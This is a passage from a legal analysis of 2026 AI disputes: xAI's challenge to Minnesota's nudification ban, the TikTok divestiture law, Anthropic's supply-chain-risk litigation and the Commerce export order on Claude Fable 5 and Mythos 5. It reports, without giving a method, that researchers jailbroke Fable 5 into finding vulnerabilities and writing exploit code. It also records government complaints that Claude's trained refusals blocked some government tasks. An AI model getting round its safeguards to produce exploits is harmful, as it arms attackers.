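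Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted xAI's request for a suspension in one sentence, without explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the whole law as on hold. But xAI had asked the trial court to stop enforcement only against xAI, so Minnesota may still be able to enforce the ban against other companies.

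The order is surprising because the Eighth Circuit has been strict about irreparable harm. Earlier in 2026, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from the likelihood of a free speech violation. In xAI's case, the judges may have thought the speech claim unusually strong, or disagreed that the company had delayed. They may also have wanted to protect xAI from large penalties until they could hear the case.

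### Whose speech a model's output might be

A model has no constitutional rights, so any protection for its output must come from the rights of people or companies. Those rights could belong to the developer, the user who gives the instructions, or the person who reads or sees the result.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue for First Amendment protection of AI output. They compare developers to editors, because developers choose the training data and adjust how a model answers. They add that users write and draw with models, as they do with other tools, and that readers have a right to receive information whatever its source. The Supreme Court relied on that right in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from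 abroad.

Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, nobody communicates through a model's answer, because the developer does not know what the model will produce and may well disagree with it. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful.

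Who has the strongest speech claim probably depends on the product. Someone who uploads a photograph and describes a change is using Grok much like a paintbrush, so the user's claim is strong. A student who asks a chatbot about history is mainly receiving information, so a claim as a listener fits better. The developer's claim is strongest when it has deliberately shaped an answer, for example by training a model to present both sides of a political dispute. If a developer says it could not have foreseen an output, it helps its defence against liability but weakens its claim to be the speaker.

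Rules on design may be easier to defend than rules on output. In March 2026, a Minnesota state judge treated a lawsuit over TikTok's addictive features as one about conduct, not speech. Courts could uphold a requirement to verify users' ages or limit how long they chat on the same reasoning. Minnesota's ban is harder to classify as a rule on design or on output, because it prohibits a feature that makes a certain kind of picture.

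### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on chatbot speech came in a private lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She also treated the app as a product under liability law where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas in the conversations.

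But Conway did let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech, which helps xAI. Minnesota cites her ruling only for the point about products. The state can distinguish the ruling on users' rights, because Character Technologies wanted its users to have the conversations at issue, whereas xAI says it does not want its users to make nudified images.

Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other judges. Frank avoided the issue in September, and the Eighth Circuit could do the same by ruling only on xAI's delay.

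### Section 230 and generated content

X, the social media platform under the same ownership as xAI, raised Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 as another defence when it challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law in 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that states can therefore regulate the people who make deepfakes, but only Congress can regulate the platforms.

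xAI did not use this defence against the nudification ban. Section 230 does not protect a service that is itself responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. If a user posts a fake nude made elsewhere, X only hosts it, but when Grok makes the image, xAI's own model draws it.

A developer could reply that the user supplies the photograph and the request, while the model only carries out instructions. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. xAI would probably lose under that test, because Grok adds the body that makes a nudified image unlawful. A developer would have a better case if its model only summarised a defamatory article that a user had pasted in.

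Section 230 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that output is the developer's own speech, because a company using it has to say that the content came from someone else. xAI's complaint refers to pictures "that users create", which would suit a Section 230 defence but gives up much of the argument that xAI is the speaker.

### Comparison with *Kohls v. Bonta*

A California case shows how both defences can defeat a deepfake law. Christopher Kohls had posted a parody campaign advertisement that faked Kamala Harris's voice. In 2024 California barred people from distributing materially deceptive content around an election (AB 2839) and required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content (AB 2655). Kohls sued, and X and other companies brought related challenges.

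Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a label in text as large as any other on the screen, and a label that size would have covered Kohls's whole video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds and held that Section 230 barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against the platforms that had sued.

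Minnesota's nudification ban should be easier to defend on free speech grounds than California's restrictions on election deepfakes. Speech about elections is at the centre of First Amendment protection. A candidate can also answer a fake speech with a real one, but someone whose classmates have seen a fake nude cannot undo the harm by explaining that it is fake. Section 230 is less of an obstacle too, because Minnesota is regulating tools that make the images, while California was regulating platforms that hosted other people's videos. But Minnesota's ban shares one fault with California's restrictions, since it may cover realistic satire that harms nobody's privacy.

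Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit denied him a preliminary injunction. That law applies only if a person "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake (quoted in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The legislature could fix much of what is wrong with the nudification ban by adding a similar condition.

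### A rule against help with biological weapons

Minnesota's argument about tools would be weaker if a state required frontier models to refuse detailed help with making biological weapons and fined the developer for each answer that gave such help. A written explanation gives information to a person who reads and understands it, and the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech. If a court treated the output as speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, because the rule depends on the subject of the answer, unless an exception applied.

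The most relevant exception covers speech integral to a crime, such as a request to a hitman or instructions to an accomplice. A user who asks a model for help with a planned attack has no First Amendment defence, but the developer is generally liable for helping with a crime only if it had intent or knowledge. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed a lawsuit against the publisher of a murder manual, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help killers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew terrorists used their services.

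The exception would therefore cover someone who builds a model for terrorists, but rarely the developer of a general model whose safeguards failed. A state could bring its rule closer to the exception by penalising only developers that release a model knowing it reliably gives such help. These developers would still not intend any particular attack, so a court might not accept the comparison.

If no exception applied, the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Preventing an engineered epidemic is plainly a compelling interest, but the state would also need evidence that the rule would help. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the studies did not show that the games caused harm. The state would need tests showing that models help would-be attackers substantially more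 than a library does.

The Supreme Court required less proof in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it upheld a federal ban on giving designated terrorist groups expert advice, even on peaceful methods. But it deferred to Congress and the executive on national security and foreign affairs. A state legislature could not expect the same deference, so the federal government would be better placed to defend an identical rule.

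A developer would suggest milder measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or prosecuting people who try to build weapons. Minnesota has answered similar suggestions by arguing that such measures come too late. That argument is much stronger for biological weapons, since prosecution can't stop an epidemic that has begun. But DNA orders are screened before an attack, so the state would have to show that screening misses dangers that a refusal would prevent.

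The harder problem is that nearly everyone who asks how a virus becomes more contagious is a student, doctor or vaccine researcher, so a rule that blocked the whole topic would mostly restrict legitimate work. By contrast, many of the images that Minnesota bans violate someone's privacy. Under *Moody*, a facial challenge to a broad rule on biology could therefore be easier to win than one to the nudification ban, even though the biology rule aims to prevent far worse harm. Strict liability would add to the problem, because a developer facing a fine for every dangerous answer would also refuse many harmless ones.

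A narrower rule could apply only to practical steps for producing or spreading a weapon and require reasonable care instead of perfect results. It could also exclude information that is already public, as SB 53 does in its definition of catastrophic risk. But that exclusion is hard to apply, because a model can be dangerous by combining scattered public facts and correcting a user's mistakes.

The state could also let developers give fuller answers to verified laboratories. Established researchers would then lose little, but independent scientists and students might not qualify. They could cite *Lamont*, since they too would have to identify themselves to receive information. The state would reply that the law in *Lamont* burdened access to political ideas, while this one would restrict only instructions for a weapon.

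## National security claims in court: TikTok and Anthropic

Recent disputes over TikTok and Anthropic show how much courts' deference to the federal government on national security can vary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. In 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, labelled the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. One court struck down the label under one statute, while a different court upheld it under the other.

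Neither case involved a safety rule for AI. The Anthropic dispute was closer to the opposite, because the government penalised the company for keeping its own restrictions on how customers could use its model.

### The law against TikTok

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024, with large majorities in both houses. The Act named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, and let the president add other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. From 19 January 2025, app stores and hosting companies could not distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance had sold it. Companies such as Apple and Google faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who gained access through a violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was around $850 billion.

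TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued under the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law in December 2024. The Supreme Court also upheld it in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline, but applied a less demanding test.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that a law about who owns a platform restricts speech. They then applied the version of intermediate scrutiny for laws that do not target the content of speech, because the government's main aim, keeping Americans' data away from China, had nothing to do with what people posted. Laws that single out one speaker often face a stricter test, but the Court thought TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently.

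The government also wanted to keep China from secretly manipulating which videos people saw, an aim much harder to separate from content. The Court avoided this problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data.

The government had no public proof that China had taken American users' data from TikTok. It pointed to the amount of data the app collects, to Chinese laws that require companies to assist intelligence agencies, and to China's long effort to build datasets on Americans. TikTok replied that China had more efficient ways to spy. The Court held that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, without relying on the classified material the government had filed.

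The court also accepted the government's reasons for rejecting a milder solution. ByteDance had spent years negotiating a security agreement under which Oracle, an American company, would store the data, but officials concluded that they could not verify compliance.

This is the most useful part of the ruling for anyone defending a precautionary rule, because the harm was only predicted. But the Court stressed that its decision was narrow, and the prediction concerned a hostile government with a record of similar conduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral.

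### What became of the ban

TikTok went offline for about half a day. On 20 January President Trump, who had just taken office, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump made no such certification and repeatedly postponed enforcement over the next year. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores in February 2025 after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties.

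In January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture led by Oracle and two investment firms. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% stake that the Act treats as foreign control. The venture licenses and retrains ByteDance's recommendation algorithm, and some members of Congress questioned whether the deal complied with the Act's ban on cooperating with ByteDance over the algorithm.

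The government won unanimously in court and then left the law unenforced. Outsiders could do little about it because, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts rarely order the executive to enforce a statute. A federal law on frontier models could go unenforced in the same way if only the executive could enforce it.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical way to enforce them.

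The Department did not object at first. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal attacks on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

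On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

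Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the one under Section 3252 unprecedented.

| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defence procurement law enacted in 2010–11 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also extracting data or "otherwise" manipulating a product |
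| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it | Required beforehand, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Congress sends challenges under Section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit.

### The injunction and the refused stay

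In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending the Section 3252 designation, the president's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She found that such broad measures did not appear to serve the government's stated security interests. The Department could still stop buying Claude by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency order to lift the injunction.

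On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The three judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They also recognised that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", as quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

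The court decided the matter on the balance of hardships. The judges described Anthropic's side as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The order shows that wartime procurement can outweigh irreparable harm, even when a company brings a speech claim.

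### Lin's judgment for Anthropic

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. To prove retaliation in the Ninth Circuit, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

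The main evidence was the government's own four-page memorandum, written by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew when it insisted on its terms, and grew further when it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

The government argued that it was acting as a customer, a role in which it has more freedom to respond to what its contractors say. Lin replied that a ban across all agencies, combined with a boycott by private companies, went far beyond managing a contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

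On due process, she relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless there is a specific need for urgency, the government must notify a company before giving it such a label, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

Earlier notice might have changed the result, because the memorandum wrongly warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. A deployed model does not change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Department tests each new version before use. The government eventually dropped the warning and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

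Lin also held that the designation violated the statute. Section 3252 concerns adversaries who may covertly sabotage a system, not suppliers that openly insist on contract terms. The Department had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the official required by its own rules to assess the risk had not assessed it.

She also thought the security rationale was a pretext. Hegseth had announced the outcome before Michael wrote the assessment. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

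Lin struck down the designation and made the injunction permanent. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by issuing the order to agencies. The Section 4713 designation still stood, as *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) emphasises in its subtitle.

### The government's case

The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. It had reasons to worry about relying on the company. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive later questioned the model's use in a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits.

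Lin gave these incidents little weight because Anthropic had resolved the health agency's problem and told the Department that it did not object to the operation. But a commander could reasonably hesitate to depend on a supplier that might object to the next operation. The continuing talks don't prove that the Department acted in bad faith, because a military can value a product and still distrust the terms of supply.

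The government also argued that cancelling its own contracts would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supplied. Lin answered that this concern did not appear in the memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules can also restrict subcontractors.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that courts may review national security claims but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for Hegseth's boycott, which would have covered a contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' questions.

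### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the Department's view that Claude might not perform as needed. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, which had stopped Claude from completing some government tasks. The disagreement over the overseas operation added to the uncertainty.

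The majority also found the procedure fair. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court in a letter on 4 June, three months after the designation, that it had received the Department's decision on reconsideration.

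The retaliation claim failed on causation. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, and the Department had responded with a large contract. The Department acted against Anthropic only when it refused the "all lawful uses" term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling", which was that the announcement, "for all its flourishes", was about the contract.

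Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech claim.

Critics of the majority have focused on the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges used a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

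On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

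For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its other business with defence companies.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. One uses the terms "adversary" and "subvert", while the other uses the broader terms "person" and "manipulate". An American company with a top-secret clearance is certainly a "person", but it is hard to call it an adversary.

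The disagreement about retaliation is harder to explain, because both courts relied on the same sequence of events. Katsas observed that Anthropic had spoken out for years without being punished, and Lin observed that the same was true of its restrictions, which it had kept for two years. In February the company refused a direct demand and criticised the government in a single public statement, so the timing cannot show which of the two provoked the response. The demand was fairly new, which slightly helps the government's case.

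The scope of the penalties is better evidence, because a customer that distrusts a product stops using it but has no obvious reason to stop an arts agency from using it to design a website. Lin reviewed those wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain, which looks much more like a contract dispute. The courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Lin made the government prove that it would have acted without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit's majority asked whether Anthropic had proved that the speech was the cause.

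### A federal statute limiting frontier models

Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation and failed negotiation, and gave ByteDance about nine months to sell. TikTok had a full hearing in court before the ban began. The law's main purpose did not depend on the opinions TikTok or its users expressed. In Anthropic's case, an official gave the company three days, announced the penalty on social media and produced written reasons afterwards, in which the official cited the company's public statements against it.

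The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that the government can win without the advantages it had against TikTok, at least when it is choosing what to buy for its own use. Courts would not give the government the same leeway to limit by law what developers may sell to the public. Neither supply chain statute could authorize a wider cut-off, such as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

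Congress would therefore be wise to gather evidence before it legislates. Courts would probably accept a forecast that a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, since officials have long experience with that threat. The case for deferring to a forecast that a model might escape human control is weaker, because that threat has less history and involves no foreign adversary.

Unlike a ban on certain answers, a duty to protect a model from theft or a licence that depends on computing power has little to do with the ideas a model expresses. A court could therefore apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did to the TikTok law. If the court applied strict scrutiny instead, the government could cite the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the TikTok law even under that test, though the Supreme Court did not adopt its reasoning.

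A statute should define the developers it covers by what their models can do or how those models were trained, not by name. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. TikTok argued in the D.C. Circuit that the law forcing its sale was a bill of attainder, but lost because the court saw the law as a way to prevent harm, not as a punishment. An American developer named in a statute after a public quarrel with the president would have a better claim.

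If the statute let an official restrict an individual model, it should normally require that the developer receive notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond before the order takes effect. For emergencies, Congress could allow a short temporary order followed by a prompt hearing. Hearing from the developer would also improve decisions. Anthropic, for example, could have explained within days that it could not switch off a deployed model.

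If trained refusals can be evidence of a supply chain risk, as the D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests, a developer might lose military contracts for obeying a law that requires its models to refuse dangerous requests. Congress could prevent this by prohibiting the government from excluding a developer solely because it complied with a safety duty.

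## The 2026 federal order that cut off two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the supply chain designations in court, the Commerce Department issued an order under export control law to stop foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone that evening, and the order stayed in force until 30 June. No court ruled on it, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a customer that did sue dropped its case after access returned. The order's legal basis looks doubtful, but export law makes such orders unusually hard to challenge.

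### The jailbreak and the shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

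The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and all could produce the same exploit code.

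Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times based on a copy of the letter, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to the customer's complaint, as summarised in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

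The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Its customers would have faced a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company could break such an order if its internal software automatically sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

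The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data. If the government issued a similar order now, the company might be able to keep serving Americans.

### How access returned

Anthropic publicly disputed the order but did not challenge it in court. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

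Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Three days later, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether he had followed the required procedure. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

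Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes these promises as conditions of Fable 5's return.

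A lawsuit might not have been much slower, since Judge Lin had suspended one of the supply chain designations 17 days after Anthropic sued. But a court could only have blocked the order, and the company also needed to resolve the dispute over its safeguards. Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, which gave it another reason to avoid a long public fight.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

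The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that could threaten national security. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and usually stays confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never issued one as broad as the Anthropic order.

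The letter cited two legal provisions that fit its scope poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one is a regulation on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The larger difficulty is that neither model left the country. An export normally means sending an item abroad, but releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". For example, a company might need a licence to show a foreign engineer the design of an advanced chip.

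Export law best fits model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Sending them abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic keeps its weights on its own servers, as Rozenshtein points out, so a control on weights alone would affect its foreign engineers and almost none of its customers.

A customer of a hosted model sends a question over the internet and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review argues that this is probably not a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if nothing about the technology is revealed, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer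 can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this. The risk might justify limiting suspiciously heavy use, but it does little to justify requiring a Canadian lawyer to get a licence to draft a contract with the model.

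Commerce could also treat some of a model's answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which might cover instructions for a cyberweapon. But the June order restricted every answer, including harmless ones such as recipes. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable for any narrower order to work if it defended the order on this basis.

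In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover remote use. The bill is modest evidence for that, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has.

A Commerce rule of 19 November 2026 supports the same conclusion. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule does this by requiring a licence to export or transfer the chips those centres use. Commerce therefore did not need to claim that renting a chip is an export.

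The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Commerce had never enforced it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Without that classification, Commerce would probably need another letter or a new rule to control a particular model's weights.

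### The exemption from ordinary court review

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision usually relies on the Administrative Procedure Act. That law requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules, and it lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. Congress exempted export controls from both provisions. Anthropic therefore could not use the Act to argue that Lutnick ignored evidence about other models, which may have been its best argument.

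A court can still stop an official who acts entirely outside the law, but the test is hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department could not restrict exports to it over alleged human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit refused an injunction. It held that the export statute's exemption barred ordinary review, so the company had to show a clear violation of a specific and mandatory limit. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described the same kind of claim as a last resort that rarely succeeds.

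A judge could thus think that Commerce misread the word "export" and still leave the June order in place, because the statute doesn't expressly say that hosted access is not an export. The procedure might be easier to attack. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members ask whether Commerce completed the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. Commerce would reply that it has the power to impose interim controls so that it can act first and consult later.

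Two Supreme Court decisions on agency power help a challenger less than they might seem to. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, but it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply here. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. An 18-day order against one company may not be important enough, and some justices doubt that the rule applies to national security.

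The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims even though a statute prevented ordinary review, because Congress had not clearly excluded such claims. Anthropic could have argued that it was denied due process because it received no written reasons or hearing. The government would have answered that officials spent hours discussing the problem with the company first, and that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreigners. The second argument is less convincing when applied to customers and employees inside the United States.

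Anthropic could also have claimed retaliation, as it did over the supply chain designations, but this claim would have been weaker than the one Judge Lin accepted in August. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, and Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had improved its filter.

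A developer can also ignore an order and argue in its defence that the order is invalid. A court would then have to decide what "export" means, and judges tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. But a wilful violation of export law carries up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would take the risk.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

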